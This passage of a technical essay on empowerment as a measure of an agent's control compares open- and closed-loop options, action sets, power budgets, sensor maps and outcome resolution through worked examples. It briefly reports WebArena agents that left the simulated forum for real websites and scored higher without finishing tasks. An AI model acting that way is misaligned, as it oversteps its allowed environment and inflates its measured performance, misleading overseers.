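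The first two rows contain a reversal that Gregor and colleagues don't comment on. The open grid scores slightly higher with open-loop options, and the four rooms score much higher with closed-loop ones. Nobody designed these grids to produce a reversal, but they are weaker evidence than the levers because the open-loop gap is small and the scores come from learning agents rather than exact calculation.

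### What later skill learning adopted

Gregor and colleagues proposed two learning algorithms. The first gives the agent a fixed list of options and trains it to make each one end in a recognizably different state. The second has no list. It treats each trajectory as an option and rewards actions that an observer could infer from the final state.

Kwon (2020), in *Variational Intrinsic Control Revisited*, found that the second algorithm's reward is biased when the environment involves chance. An option defined as a whole trajectory includes chance events as well as actions, but the reward contains only the terms for actions. The missing terms cancel out in a deterministic world. When chance is involved, the error accumulates along the trajectory, and in Kwon's tests the algorithm failed to reach distant rooms in a random grid. Kwon proposed two corrections, which both estimate the missing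 terms by modeling the environment's transitions. The one Kwon tested on that grid reached every room. The bias also matters for the comparison of noisy grids, because Gregor and colleagues used their second algorithm there.

However, the corrected score also counts luck. A trajectory determines its own final state, so the score equals the entropy of the final state, whatever the source of that entropy. For a coin that the agent can see but not touch, the original reward is zero, but Kwon's corrected score is 1 bit, the same as process empowerment. Closed-loop empowerment, with policies as inputs, is zero.

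Later work on skills mostly built on Gregor and colleagues' first algorithm or something similar. *The Journey is the Reward* (Binas, Ozair and Bengio, 2019) lists three earlier methods that use open-loop sequences, including the original definition, and three that use closed-loop options. One of the closed-loop methods comes from *Diversity Is All You Need* (Eysenbach and colleagues, 2018), which extended Gregor and colleagues' algorithm and fixed the probabilities of the options in advance. Binas and colleagues also use closed-loop options, but count two trajectories as different even if they end in the same state.

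A fixed list of options adds another limit on competence. Gregor and colleagues used 30 options in their first grid experiment, which caps the score at $\log_2 30$, or 4.9 bits. If an agent learned to use all 30 perfectly in two situations, one with 40 distinguishable outcomes and one with 400, both situations would get the same score.

### The case for open-loop measurement

The open-loop definition came first, and *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) still uses it for single-agent empowerment. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* uses the closed-loop definition because the person it models can watch the state as they act.

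The main practical argument is cost. Salge and colleagues point out that an open-loop sequence can be treated as a single action with no inner structure, so standard methods for computing capacity apply. With two actions and two possible observations at each step, there are 32 five-step sequences but more than two billion deterministic five-step policies. Directed information avoids listing them all, but the problem remains hard in general. *Shannon meets Gödel-Tarski-Löb* (2026) shows that for channels with a finite number of internal states, no algorithm can always decide whether the long-run capacity with feedback exceeds a given threshold. (With a fixed, finite horizon, the calculation is merely expensive.)

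In 2013, Salge and colleagues expected feedback to make little difference in most scenarios. It makes none in deterministic worlds, such as the original mazes. It also doesn't raise the capacity of a memoryless channel, in which each result depends only on the latest input, although it can make communication over the channel simpler. In Gregor and colleagues' noisy grids, however, feedback increased the effective number of reachable states by a factor of two to ten. Saving computation is a weak reason to ignore feedback if doing so reverses rankings.

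A better argument is that some agents can't react. If the light comes on too late, or the agent's sensors are too slow, 0 bits is the right score for the cue lever. Some learned policies also commit to several actions at a time. *Bidirectional Decoding* (2024) analyzes such policies when they imitate an expert. Under its assumptions, a policy that observes at every step stays closer to the expert in highly random environments, but committing to a chunk of actions can work better in nearly deterministic ones. This is consistent with the rule that closed-loop capacity is never lower than open-loop capacity, because the rule assumes the agent ignores its observations whenever doing so is better, and a learned policy may not.

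Gregor and colleagues reject the open-loop measure, writing that "one should not use open loop policies even to measure empowerment". They compare it to walking or driving around a city with every movement fixed in advance, which would almost certainly end in an accident. The comparison is persuasive for people, who can see where they are going. But Gregor and colleagues also say that options an agent can't learn to use are of no use to it, and by that standard an agent that can't see the traffic shouldn't get credit for being able to avoid it.

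## What counts as an action

In a board game, the rules determine which actions are available. A motor, however, can apply any force up to its maximum for any length of time, so someone has to decide which forces and durations to treat as separate actions.

### Duplicate actions make no difference

Some of these decisions are harmless. If two buttons do the same thing, removing one leaves empowerment unchanged, because capacity is a maximum over all ways of choosing actions, including never pressing the spare button. Adding a button that randomly does what one of two other buttons would do doesn't change empowerment either. Nor do such buttons affect POWER, since every goal has a best policy that doesn't use them.

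This works only because capacity takes a maximum over the ways the agent could choose its actions. Jung, Polani and Stone (2012), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, imagine an agent with 100 actions, of which 99 lead to one state and the last leads to another. If the agent picks actions uniformly at random, it almost always ends up in the first state, and the mutual information is only about 0.05 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms). Capacity is 0.69 nats, or 1 bit, because the agent has two distinct choices. Capacity therefore ranks this agent above the person with the faulty lamp switch, who has 0.53 bits, whereas mutual information under uniformly random actions would rank it below.

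Many long action sequences lead to the same outcome. In another example from the same paper, an agent has two actions, and some combinations of them lead into a trap. From one state, capacity corresponds to two outcomes at every horizon from one step to five. With uniformly random actions, the effective number of outcomes falls from 2 to 1.14 at five steps, because most of the 32 possible sequences end in the trap.

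### A dial and a panel

Suppose an agent can turn a dial with a single push, and a harder push turns it further. The dial always stops at one of eight notches. In another situation, the agent faces a panel with three buttons, each of which lights a different lamp.

The push can have any strength, but a modeler might allow only two strengths, weak and strong. The dial can then reach two notches, which gives 1 bit. With eight suitable strengths, it can reach every notch, which gives 3 bits. The panel gives 1.58 bits in both cases, so it ranks above the dial if the modeler divides the push coarsely and below it if the modeler divides it finely.

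Allowing a hundred strengths would still give the dial 3 bits, since the extra ones are duplicates. A modeler could therefore keep adding strengths until the score stopped rising. This wouldn't work if the dial could stop anywhere and the sensor reported its exact position, because every new strength would produce a new outcome. Salge and colleagues point out that in a noiseless simulation like this, empowerment can grow to the logarithm of the number of actions, which they call meaningless. Noise or the resolution of the outcomes then has to set the limit.

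Computing time often determines how finely researchers divide a range of actions. Jung and colleagues' method needs a finite number of actions, so for a pendulum whose motor can apply any torque from −5 to 5, they allow only −5, −2.5, 0, 2.5 and 5. Over three steps, these five values give 125 sequences. Nine values would give 729, and the calculation would take about 34 times as long, because the time grows with the square of the number of sequences. A coarse division can still work. With five values, the pendulum swung up and balanced almost as it did under a controller designed for that goal.

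### How long a step lasts

The length of a step can also reverse a ranking, even when the time horizon is fixed. Suppose a robot in a corridor can roll left or right at one meter per second or stand still, and the outcome is its position after two seconds. If it chooses only once, it can reach three positions. If it chooses again after one second, it can reach five, and with half-second steps it can reach nine. A second robot must go through one of four doors, which locks behind it, so it has four outcomes regardless of step length. The corridor robot's empowerment is 1.58 bits with one two-second step, which ranks it below the second robot's 2 bits, but 2.32 bits with two one-second steps, which ranks it above.

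Jung and colleagues make each action last four simulation steps in two of their tasks, which lets them look further ahead without considering more sequences. They say they chose the horizon, step size and noise separately for each task by trial and error, looking for the shortest horizon that would "achieve the desired effect". Their idea of what each machine should do therefore influenced the settings, although the formula contains no goal.

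### Ready-made actions

A modeler can also treat a whole pattern of behavior as one action. Jung and colleagues do this for the acrobot, a two-link robot that resembles a gymnast on a high bar and can apply force only at the hips. Its two basic actions apply full torque in one direction or the other. These are enough to swing it up, but staying in a handstand requires torques in between, so Jung and colleagues add a third action, "balance", which applies the torque computed by a controller designed for the handstand.

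Far from the handstand, this controller hits the torque limits, so "balance" duplicates one of the other two actions. The balance action can increase empowerment only where the robot can get close to a handstand within the horizon. With all three actions available, the empowerment-maximizing robot swings up and stays in a handstand. The balance action can't perform the swing-up, so that part results from maximizing empowerment. But the designers gave the robot extra options in the position they hoped it would choose, which makes this weaker evidence for goal-free motivation than the pendulum.

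Different action sets can also represent different bodies. In a simulated world of blocks, Salge and colleagues gave the same empowerment-maximizing controller to three agents that could pick up and place blocks. The climber built staircases, the flyer cleared blocks out of its way, and the agent that could neither climb nor fly mostly stayed where it was. When they calculated how much empowerment each type of agent would have in the others' worlds, a climber had more than a flyer in the world with staircases but less in the cleared world.

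### How large actions may be

A modeler can also limit the size of a continuous action instead of dividing it into levels. The standard model is the linear Gaussian channel, in which the outcome is the action multiplied by a gain $g$, plus normally distributed noise. With no limit, the agent could choose actions so far apart that noise would almost never confuse their outcomes, and capacity would be infinite. The modeler therefore caps the average squared action at $P$, the power budget. ("Power" here means signal strength, not POWER.) If the noise has variance 1, the capacity is $\tfrac12\log_2(1+g^2P)$.

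When there are several motors, a change of coordinates splits the channel into independent directions, each with its own gain. The agent then divides its power budget by water-filling. It first puts power into the direction with the highest gain, where each additional unit increases capacity by less than the one before. Once another direction would give the same increase per unit, the agent begins to put power there too. With squared gains of 16 and 4, for example, the second direction gets nothing until $P$ exceeds 3/16.

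Now compare a cart on a rail, which has one direction with a squared gain of 16, and a puck on a table, which has two directions with a squared gain of 4 each. The puck's directions are equally good, so each gets half of the budget. The capacities are

$$\text{cart: } \tfrac12\log_2(1+16P), \qquad \text{puck: } 2\times\tfrac12\log_2\!\big(1+4\cdot\tfrac{P}{2}\big)=\log_2(1+2P).$$

They are equal when $1+16P=(1+2P)^2$, which gives $P=3$.

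| Power budget $P$ | Cart | Puck |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.04 bits | 1.58 bits |
| 3 | 2.81 bits | 2.81 bits |
| 10 | 3.67 bits | 4.39 bits |

The cart ranks higher when $P<3$ because its one direction is very sensitive, but the puck overtakes it above $P=3$ because it has two directions to use. When $P$ is large, doubling it adds half a bit for the cart and a whole bit for the puck. Only the ratio of power to noise matters, so changing the sensor noise can also reverse the ranking.

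Salge and colleagues found such reversals, which they call inversions, in their pendulum model. As they increased the power budget, a new region of high empowerment appeared around the pendulum's lowest position, and with enough power their controller left the pendulum hanging there instead of swinging it up. They suggest that a weak motor needs a favorable position, while a strong one can reach everything important from the bottom.

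The form of the budget matters as well as its size. If each of the puck's motors had its own budget of $P$, instead of sharing one, the puck would overtake the cart at $P=0.5$. For any $P$ between 0.5 and 3, the ranking depends on whether the motors share a budget. Salge and colleagues acknowledge that they limit the average squared action to make the problem tractable, and that a fixed minimum and maximum would be more natural for a robot arm. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* still uses an average budget, and lists it among the adjustable parameters of its model, along with the sensor and the horizon.

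The same paper shows how much motor strength can matter when agents interact. In its example, an elastic tendon connects two pendulums, and each agent maximizes its own empowerment. If one motor is much stronger, its pendulum tends to reach the upright position and keep the other from doing so. If the motors are similar and strong enough, both pendulums can end up upright.

### Keeping only a few sequences

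With four possible moves, there are 4,096 six-step sequences and more than a billion 15-step ones. *Self-Motivated Composition of Strategic Action Policies* (Anthony, 2017) describes impoverished empowerment, a method developed with Polani and Nehaniv for looking further ahead with a reasonable amount of computation. The agent examines every short sequence, groups those with similar results, and keeps the most informative sequence from each group. It then extends only these and repeats. Keeping 16 sequences after every five steps reduces the number to examine over 15 steps from about a billion to 33,792.

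This limit introduces a preference for places that are hard to reach. Sequences that lead to the same place share its contribution to empowerment, so each seems less informative than a sequence that is the only way to reach somewhere else. On an open grid, six moves can end in 49 cells. Four hundred sequences return to the starting cell, but only one ends six cells to the north. The only cells reached by a single sequence are those six cells due north, south, east and west, so an agent that can keep just four sequences would keep the ones that lead there. In Anthony's tests, which included walls, the four sequences that the agent kept also led to cells that no other sequence could reach.

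Anthony considers this preference for extremes a shortcoming because it leaves out central places. The preference also means that duplicates are no longer harmless, since adding a second route to a place makes the agent less likely to keep either route. The selection improved when each move had a 5% chance of being random. The agent then chose sequences whose endpoints were hard to confuse, such as one through each of four doors.

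Like Gregor and colleagues' fixed list of options, a limit of four sequences caps the score, here at 2 bits. Anthony and co-authors stopped using the measure to judge states and used it only to select actions.

In their block-world experiments, Salge and colleagues use a shortcut with the opposite bias. The agent has about 15 quadrillion 15-step sequences, so they sample 1,000 at random and count the different places those sequences reach. If a fraction $p$ of all sequences lead to an outcome, the chance of finding it in $m$ samples is $1-(1-p)^m$. On the open grid, 1,000 samples would reach the cell six steps north only 22% of the time, but would almost certainly reach the starting cell.

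This bias can reverse the ranking of two situations. Suppose one has ten outcomes, one of which results from 91% of sequences and the others from 1% each. Its empowerment is 3.32 bits, but 100 random tries find only 6.7 outcomes on average. Its estimated empowerment would therefore usually be lower than that of a situation with eight equally common outcomes, whose true empowerment is 3 bits. Salge and colleagues think the bias may be helpful, because an agent is less likely to lose access to a place it can reach by many routes. That is a sensible reason to value extra routes, but ordinary empowerment gives them no value.

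### Skill, strength and goals

When the modeler allows only two strengths of push, six of the dial's notches become unreachable. A goal distribution that ignores those six notches and gives equal weight to the other two notches and the three lamps also ranks the panel above the dial, with average attainments of 0.6 for the panel and 0.4 for the dial. Restricting the pushes might therefore seem equivalent to not caring about the six notches.

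But suppose that in a third situation, six preset buttons set the same dial to exactly those six notches. The presets give 2.58 bits, which is more than either the panel or the coarsely controlled dial. The goal distribution that ignores the six notches would rank the presets last. No other goal distribution can rank them above the dial if the agent can push with all eight strengths, because the agent can then reach all six preset notches and two more. So an agent has a reason to prefer the presets only if it can't control its push precisely.

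Dividing actions coarsely is therefore an assumption about skill. POWER depends on it too, so switching from empowerment to POWER doesn't remove the need to decide what counts as an action. If the dial and lamps stay as the agent leaves them, and rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, POWER with two strengths of push is 0.67 for the dial, 0.75 for the panel and 0.86 for the presets. With eight strengths, the dial's POWER rises to 0.89, the highest of the three.

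Impoverished empowerment also limits skill by letting the agent remember only a few plans, but goals don't explain which plans it keeps. If an agent on the open grid is equally likely to want any of the 49 cells, four sequences with different endpoints give it an average attainment of 4/49, whether those endpoints are central or extreme.

The power budget is harder to classify because $P$ limits an average over everything the agent might do, whereas a maximum size for every action would simply be an assumption about strength. If the agent uses a different action for each goal, it can exceed $P$ for a distant goal as long as it uses less for nearby ones. A real agent with one distant goal can't gain strength by using less for goals it doesn't have. POWER finds the best policy for each goal separately, so it has no such shared budget.

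## Which features of the world the sensors report

Unlike a change to the action set, a change to the sensors can alter an agent's empowerment without changing what the agent can do, because the sensors determine which results of its actions count as different.

A sensor map is a function $f$ that assigns an observation to every state of the world. Let $\mathcal{W}_n(s)$ be the set of world states that the agent can bring about in $n$ steps from $s$. In a deterministic world,

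$$\mathfrak{E}_n(s)=\log_2|f(\mathcal{W}_n(s))|.$$

Csaky (2026), in *Prediction and Empowerment*, proves this for any choice of features to observe.

This count corresponds to equally likely goals of the form "bring about observation $o$". Two world states that produce the same observation satisfy the same goals, so a feature that the sensors don't report has no weight in the goal distribution.

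### Adding and removing features

Each reported feature that can be set independently of the others multiplies the number of observations the agent can reach. An agent that can set a lamp to any of four colors has 2 bits of empowerment. If it can also open or shut a blind, and its sensors report the blind, it can reach eight observations and has 3 bits. If the blind is jammed in every situation, reporting it adds no empowerment.

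Each of these goals specifies a complete observation, such as "red lamp and open blind". People often care about only one feature, and goals of that kind can rank situations differently from empowerment. Suppose two workbenches each have three two-position switches and a six-position dial. On bench A, the agent can set all three switches but the dial is jammed. On bench B, it can turn the dial but the switches are jammed. If the sensors report every switch and the dial, A has eight reachable observations (3 bits) and B has six (2.58 bits), so empowerment ranks A higher. Now take 12 equally likely goals, one for each position of each switch and one for each position of the dial. On A, the agent can meet all six switch goals and the one dial goal that is already met, or 7 of 12. On B, it can meet all six dial goals and the three switch goals that are already met, or 9 of 12, so these goals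 rank B higher. The sensors determine which features goals can refer to, but the match with empowerment also requires goals about complete observations.

With that condition, the sensor map is more closely linked to goals than any other choice in empowerment. Removing a feature from the output doesn't change the agent's deadline, strength or precision, so an assumption about timing or skill can't explain the resulting reversal. Removing the goals that depend on that feature explains it exactly, and this rule doesn't refer to the situations being compared. Conversely, someone with a list of features they care about can turn it into a sensor map by dropping all the others, but they can give a feature a small weight only by merging some of its settings.

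The link is looser when chance is involved. A sensor, like the light above the train lever, can then supply feedback as well as define outcomes, so an agent that loses it may become less capable. If the agent keeps its feedback and only the output changes, a general bound of Csaky's limits the effect. Dropping a feature never raises empowerment, and it lowers empowerment by at most the feature's largest possible entropy given what the sensors still report. For a blind that is either open or shut, this is at most 1 bit, so dropping the blind can't reverse the order of two situations whose empowerment differs by more than 1 bit.

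### Four goals and seven toggles

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* gives an example in which the sensor map makes an extreme difference. A person has four possible goals and a board of seven on-off toggles, and interacts with them for three steps. A robot assistant decides whether the toggles or the goals respond to the person. If the robot activates the toggles, the person can flip them but can't reach any goal. If it activates the goals, the toggles freeze, and the person can go to any of the four and stay there.

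The paper measures empowerment over the whole history. With the board live, the person can flip one of seven toggles or do nothing at each of three steps. These eight choices have visibly different results, so there are $8^3=512$ histories, or 9 bits. With the goals live, the person can reach one of four goals at step 1, 2 or 3, or never reach one, which gives $4\times3+1=13$ histories, or 3.70 bits. A robot that maximizes the person's empowerment therefore makes the board live, although this reduces the person's chance of reaching each goal from 100% to zero. The paper proves that the robot makes the same choice at any horizon whenever there are more toggles than goals, and that the gap in bits grows without limit as the number of toggles or steps increases.

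Now let the sensors report only progress toward the four goals. With the board live, every history looks the same, so empowerment is zero. With the goals live it is still 3.70 bits, so the ranking reverses. The sensors don't have to report all seven toggles for the board to rank higher:

| What the sensors report | Board live, whole history | Goals live, whole history | Board live, final state | Goals live, final state |
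|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goals and seven toggles | 9 bits | 3.70 bits | 6 bits | 2.32 bits |
| Goals and two toggles | 4.75 bits | 3.70 bits | 2 bits | 2.32 bits |
| Goals and one toggle | 3 bits | 3.70 bits | 1 bit | 2.32 bits |
| Goals only | 0 bits | 3.70 bits | 0 bits | 2.32 bits |

The last two columns use only the state after step 3, as in the original definition of empowerment. Three steps can flip any set of up to three toggles, which gives 64 final settings of the full board. The board still ranks higher with all seven toggles, so the paper's result doesn't depend on counting histories.

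The first row shows the hidden goal distribution. The person can produce 524 different histories under one robot policy or the other. Of these, 511 involve flipping toggles, 12 involve reaching a goal, and in one nothing happens. Weighting each history equally therefore puts more than 97% of the weight on goals about the board.

The paper argues that human goals are few and coarse compared with the environments people live in. People care whether a room is clean, but not where each speck of dust is. A defender of empowerment could rightly answer that the four goals are also somebody's choice, and that a person who likes making patterns on the board would want the full sensors. The paper acknowledges that a different set of goals gives different numbers. But that means deciding whether to report the toggles requires the same judgment as deciding whether anyone has goals about them.

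### Choosing sensors for simulated agents

In engineering models, the sensor map is often a matrix. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* uses a matrix $C$ to turn the full state $X$ into an observation $CX$, and describes $C$ as selecting "the components the agent seeks to control". If $C$ is the identity matrix, the agent observes the full state.

The choice of such a matrix can reverse a ranking. For example, suppose a sled has one motor for turning and another for driving, with a shared power budget of 1 and a noise variance of 1. On ice, turning has a squared gain of 15 and driving has one of 3, while on grass the gains are swapped. If $C$ selects the sled's heading, all the power goes to turning, and empowerment is $\tfrac12\log_2 16=2$ bits on ice and $\tfrac12\log_2 4=1$ bit on grass. If $C$ selects its position, empowerment is 1 bit on ice and 2 bits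 on grass.

The paper's experiments used only one kind of sensor, which reports each agent's own angle. This was the pendulum's angle for the two pendulums joined by a tendon, and the direction of travel for a simulated flock of 125 agents. In the standard flocking model, each agent turns toward the average direction of its neighbors, and soon they all move the same way. When each agent also steered to maximize its own empowerment, the flock split into two streams moving in opposite directions. Agents avoided all moving the same way because an agent has less control over its direction when its neighbors all share one.

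According to the paper, the precise choice of sensors matters. To support this, it contrasts its results with an earlier study by Charlesworth and Turner, in which agents maximized the number of different views they could reach, and the flock stayed together and moved in one direction. But those agents also had a different objective and a fixed set of actions, so the contrast doesn't isolate the effect of the sensors. The paper predicts that other sensors would produce other patterns, but it didn't vary them.

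Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) varied the features that the sensors report in *Scaling Empowered Agents*. They trained a simulated four-legged robot, called an ant, in a closed arena with a ball. When they measured empowerment over all 42 variables, including the ant's joint angles, its position and the ball's position, the ant learned to walk to the center of the arena and stay there. When they used only the ball's position, the ant walked to the ball and learned to kick it in different directions. The ant still observed all the variables when choosing its movements, so only the definition of an outcome had changed. The empowerment scores are estimates from a learning algorithm, but the result is what the sensor-map identity predicts, because an agent far from the ball can't do much to it.

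In a second test, they used Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, and measured empowerment over the agent's inventory alone. They left out health, hunger and thirst because precise control over these would include skills such as lowering one's own health. The agent gathered materials, made tools and unlocked seven or eight of the game's 22 achievements, compared with about 5.5 for the best earlier method without external rewards. This is good evidence that the method works at scale. It is weaker evidence that goals are unnecessary, because many of the achievements consist of collecting materials or making tools, which change the inventory, and the researchers left out health because nobody wants to lower it. They chose what to measure, whereas an animal's senses come with its body. They say the restriction prevents agents from gaining empowerment through "controllable but meaningless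 variables", which fairly describes the toggles.

### Turning text into states

For an AI agent that works through text, someone has to decide when two texts describe the same state. "The agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" are different strings, but they should count as one outcome.

Song and colleagues use a learned sensor map. A pretrained language model converts each observation and action into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a small trainable network compresses it to 32 numbers. Other networks learn to distinguish the observation that actually came later from randomly chosen ones, once with the agent's action as an input and once without it. The average difference between the two scores estimates how much information the action carries about the future. In a grid game with reworded descriptions, this method's typical error was 0.05 bits, compared with 0.30 bits for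 a method that counted every string as a separate state.

They then compared the estimates with task rewards for four language models on WebArena, a set of simulated websites. In three of the four types of site, the rank correlation was between 0.83 and 0.94. The shopping site showed no clear relationship, perhaps because its tasks required reasoning about prices more than getting to the right page. Across all 16 combinations of model and site, the correlation was only 0.39, but this was still higher than the 0.16 for the best simpler measure they tried, which was based on how varied the visited states were.

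Some of the failures come from what counted as an outcome. One model left the simulated forum for real websites in 40% of its attempts, which raised its score without helping it finish the tasks. In a shop's customer service test, smaller models called tools that didn't exist and received many different error messages. The estimator counted those messages as evidence of control, so the smaller models scored higher than the larger one. Merging all error messages into one state in the sensor map would remove much of this advantage, but it would also add the assumption that differences between errors don't matter.

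The measure also gave a useful result that doesn't depend on task rewards. In a modified version of the store administration site, an agent had to find a username and password and log in. Typing valid login details averaged 0.27 bits of empowerment, and typing invalid ones averaged −0.09 bits. (This approximation can be negative, unlike true mutual information.) Logging in earned no reward itself but gave the agent access to much more of the site.

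To connect empowerment with general ability, Song and colleagues adapt the theorem from *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, whose uniform prior over rewards treats every state alike. The result therefore depends on how states are defined. If a website has 10 useful pages and 90 different error messages, the error messages get 90% of the expected reward. If all the errors count as one state, they get about 9%. The theorem refers to the true underlying states, but the estimator works with text embeddings, so applying the theorem to the estimates requires the embeddings to divide the world into the right states. The uniform prior doesn't determine this division, because it only assigns weights once the states are fixed.

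### Learning the sensor map from empowerment

Perhaps empowerment itself could determine which features matter. *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach, 2026) studies agents that learn a set of skills while a second network is trained to predict, from the starting state and a later state, which skill the agent used. That network has to represent both states, but its representations can omit anything that doesn't help with the prediction.

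They divide the state into three parts. The agent can influence the first part. It can't influence the second, but the second affects what its actions do, like the light above the train lever. The third part, like the color of a maze's walls, is one the agent can't influence and that has no effect on what it can control. They prove that at least one set of skills that maximizes empowerment ignores the third part. If the agent and the network also use no more information than they need, the learned representations ignore it too.

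The experiments support this. In maze, walking robot and simulated kitchen environments, Bastankhah and colleagues added random variables that the agent couldn't affect. The learned representations varied roughly a thousand times more with the real variables than with the random ones. A second agent that learned tasks from these representations earned more reward than one that learned from the raw, noisy observations.

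The method therefore discards noise, but it can't rank the features that an agent controls. Bastankhah and colleagues prove that if the relevant part of the world is deterministic and well enough connected, the representation of later states distinguishes every pair of states that differ in a control-relevant feature. This is an advantage if nobody knows the task yet, because the representation contains enough information to maximize any reward that depends only on those features. But the live board meets the theorem's conditions if the horizon is at least four steps, so an agent that learned from it would keep all seven toggles. If the agent never experienced the other robot policy, it would have no reason to keep the goal variables, because it couldn't affect them.

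Discarding what the agent can't control also favors some goals over others. Suppose someone can decide whether to carry an umbrella but can't affect the rain, and the rain doesn't affect whether they can pick up the umbrella. The easiest plans to tell apart are always carrying it and never carrying it, and an observer can do that without knowing the weather, so the method can discard the rain. But the person probably wants to have the umbrella when it rains, and checking whether they achieved that requires observing both the umbrella and the rain. The guarantee about future rewards doesn't cover this goal, because the reward depends on the rain, which has no effect on what the person can control.

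The representations can also lose features that do affect control. In one of the paper's examples, a door is open or locked at random when the agent arrives. An open door gives the agent many more options, but the representation of later states merges the two cases because seeing the door reveals nothing about which skill the agent used. The separate representation of starting states does distinguish them. Bastankhah and colleagues prove that in some other worlds the two representations together still miss relevant features.

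Two other proposals do rank controllable features, but both use goals. Csaky proves that an agent maximizing plain empowerment may choose to control an irrelevant feature with any number of settings, and proposes a relevance test. A controllable feature passes if changing it would affect future task reward or help the agent learn a hidden fact on a list of targets. The seven toggles would fail this test, but someone would first have to supply the reward or the list.

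In *What Is Worth Representing?*, Dai, Gopnik and colleagues (2026) apply empowerment to the agent's own model of the world. The actions are edits to that model, and the outcomes are the models that result. The exact definition contains no goals, but it counts two models as different even if they lead to identical behavior, which is much like counting every setting of the toggles. In their experiments, they therefore compare models by which goals the agent can achieve with them. When an AI system has to invent new concepts, they score each concept by how much it raises the success rate on a sample of goals, minus a penalty for added complexity. A concept that doesn't help with any of the sampled goals can't get a positive score, however much it lets the agent distinguish or control.

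## How finely outcomes are told apart

A modeler who includes an object's position in the outcome still has to decide how far apart two positions must be to count as different. Measuring position to the nearest millimeter instead of the nearest centimeter gives more possible outcomes, even though the feature being measured is the same.

Suppose a rule $g$ merges observations into cells, so that everything in one cell counts as a single outcome. For any way of choosing actions,

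$$I(A;O) = I(A;g(O)) + I(A;O\mid g(O)).$$

The last term is the information about the action that comes from differences within a cell. It can't be negative, so $I(A;g(O)) \le I(A;O)$, which is the data-processing inequality. This holds for every way of choosing actions, including the best one, so merging outcomes never raises empowerment.

Merging outcomes into cells does not reduce empowerment if the differences within each cell carry no information about the action, like the random color of the digit on Viteri and colleagues' display. If no cell contains more than $m$ outcomes, merging reduces empowerment by at most $\log_2 m$ bits, so merging outcomes in pairs reduces it by at most 1 bit.

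Coarser sensors can change rankings because they reduce empowerment by different amounts in different situations. If the sensors distinguish only high notes from low ones, the room with the eight-note keyboard drops from 3 bits to 1, while the room with the four-color lamp stays at 2 bits.

### A line and a square

In situation X, an agent can place an object anywhere along a line 1 meter long. In situation Y, it can place the object anywhere in a square with sides of 0.1 meters. The agent's hand is perfectly steady, and its sensors report which cell of a square grid the object is in. If the cells have width $w$ meters, X has $1/w$ outcomes and Y has $(0.1/w)^2$.

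| Cell width | X | Y | Share of all outcomes on the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 m | 20 outcomes, 4.32 bits | 4 outcomes, 2 bits | 83% |
| 0.01 m | 100 outcomes, 6.64 bits | 100 outcomes, 6.64 bits | 50% |
| 0.005 m | 200 outcomes, 7.64 bits | 400 outcomes, 8.64 bits | 33% |
| 0.001 m | 1,000 outcomes, 9.97 bits | 10,000 outcomes, 13.29 bits | 9% |

X ranks higher if the cells are wider than 1 centimeter, and Y ranks higher if they are narrower.

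In general, an agent that controls $d$ dimensions, with a range of $L$ in each, has $d\log_2(L/w)$ bits of empowerment when the cells have width $w$. Halving the cell width adds $d$ bits. Making the line ten times longer adds 3.32 bits whatever the cell width, but an extra dimension adds more bits the smaller the cells are. With fine enough cells, the situation with more controllable dimensions therefore always has more empowerment, however small its range. For example, a square with sides of 1 millimeter has more empowerment than a line 1 kilometer long once the cells are narrower than a nanometer.

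Because outcomes here are deterministic, empowerment ranks X and Y as if every cell were an equally likely target. Each cell width therefore corresponds to a goal distribution, which describes how exact people's wishes are, and one can state the rule before seeing the situations. But as the last column of the table shows, shrinking the cells also moves most of the goals from the line to the square, although a person could start to care more about exact positions without caring any less about the line.

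The position of the grid also affects empowerment. Suppose the cells are 5 centimeters wide and an agent can slide an object up to 1 centimeter either way. If the object starts in the middle of a cell, it stays in that cell whatever the agent does, which gives 0 bits. If it starts next to a boundary, the agent can keep it in the same cell or move it into the next one, which gives 1 bit. Shifting the grid by half a cell swaps the two scores.

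### Infinite capacity

With perfect control and perfect sensors, there is no smallest cell. An agent could encode a whole book in the decimal digits of a single position. X and Y then both have infinite empowerment, so the measure can't rank them.

Discounting doesn't keep the total information finite. Ji and colleagues consider an agent that can go directly to any point on a line and stay there. If a modeler divides the line into $n$ equal pieces, the final state carries at least $\gamma\log n$ of information about the agent's choice. This holds for every $n$, so the total has no upper limit for any $\gamma$ above zero. To get a finite number, the modeler has to choose a cell size or a noise level.

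Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, make this choice explicit. They want to compare physical agents by their bits of empowerment per joule. For continuous outcomes, they define an $\varepsilon$-resolution empowerment, which either divides the final observation into cells of size $\varepsilon$ or assumes a particular amount of sensor noise. They point out that real sensors are noisy, so infinite capacity is a problem for idealized models rather than for robots.

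They also require researchers to report the cell size or noise model and to keep it the same for every system they compare. The numbers are then "benchmark-relative rather than universal". This rule stops a system from scoring higher because someone modeled its sensors more finely, but it doesn't determine which resolution to use. If placing the object takes 10 joules in both X and Y, X scores higher with 5-centimeter cells (0.43 bits per joule to Y's 0.20), while Y scores higher with 5-millimeter cells (0.86 to X's 0.76), even though both comparisons follow the rule.

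### Noise instead of cells

Many methods for continuous systems add normally distributed noise to the outcome. Two positions then count as more distinct the less their noisy outcomes overlap. Noise has no cell boundaries, so there is no grid to place, but the modeler still has to choose a scale. When the noise is small compared with the agent's range, a standard deviation of $\sigma$ has about the same effect as cells of width $\sqrt{2\pi e}\,\sigma$, or $4.13\sigma$. With noise instead of cells, the ranking of X and Y reverses at a standard deviation between 2.4 and 3 millimeters.

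Jung and colleagues add noise to simulations that are otherwise deterministic. With too little noise, nearly every action sequence counts as distinct and empowerment barely differs between states, while too much noise makes the effects of different actions hard to distinguish. The right amount depends on how far apart the resulting states are, and therefore on the horizon.

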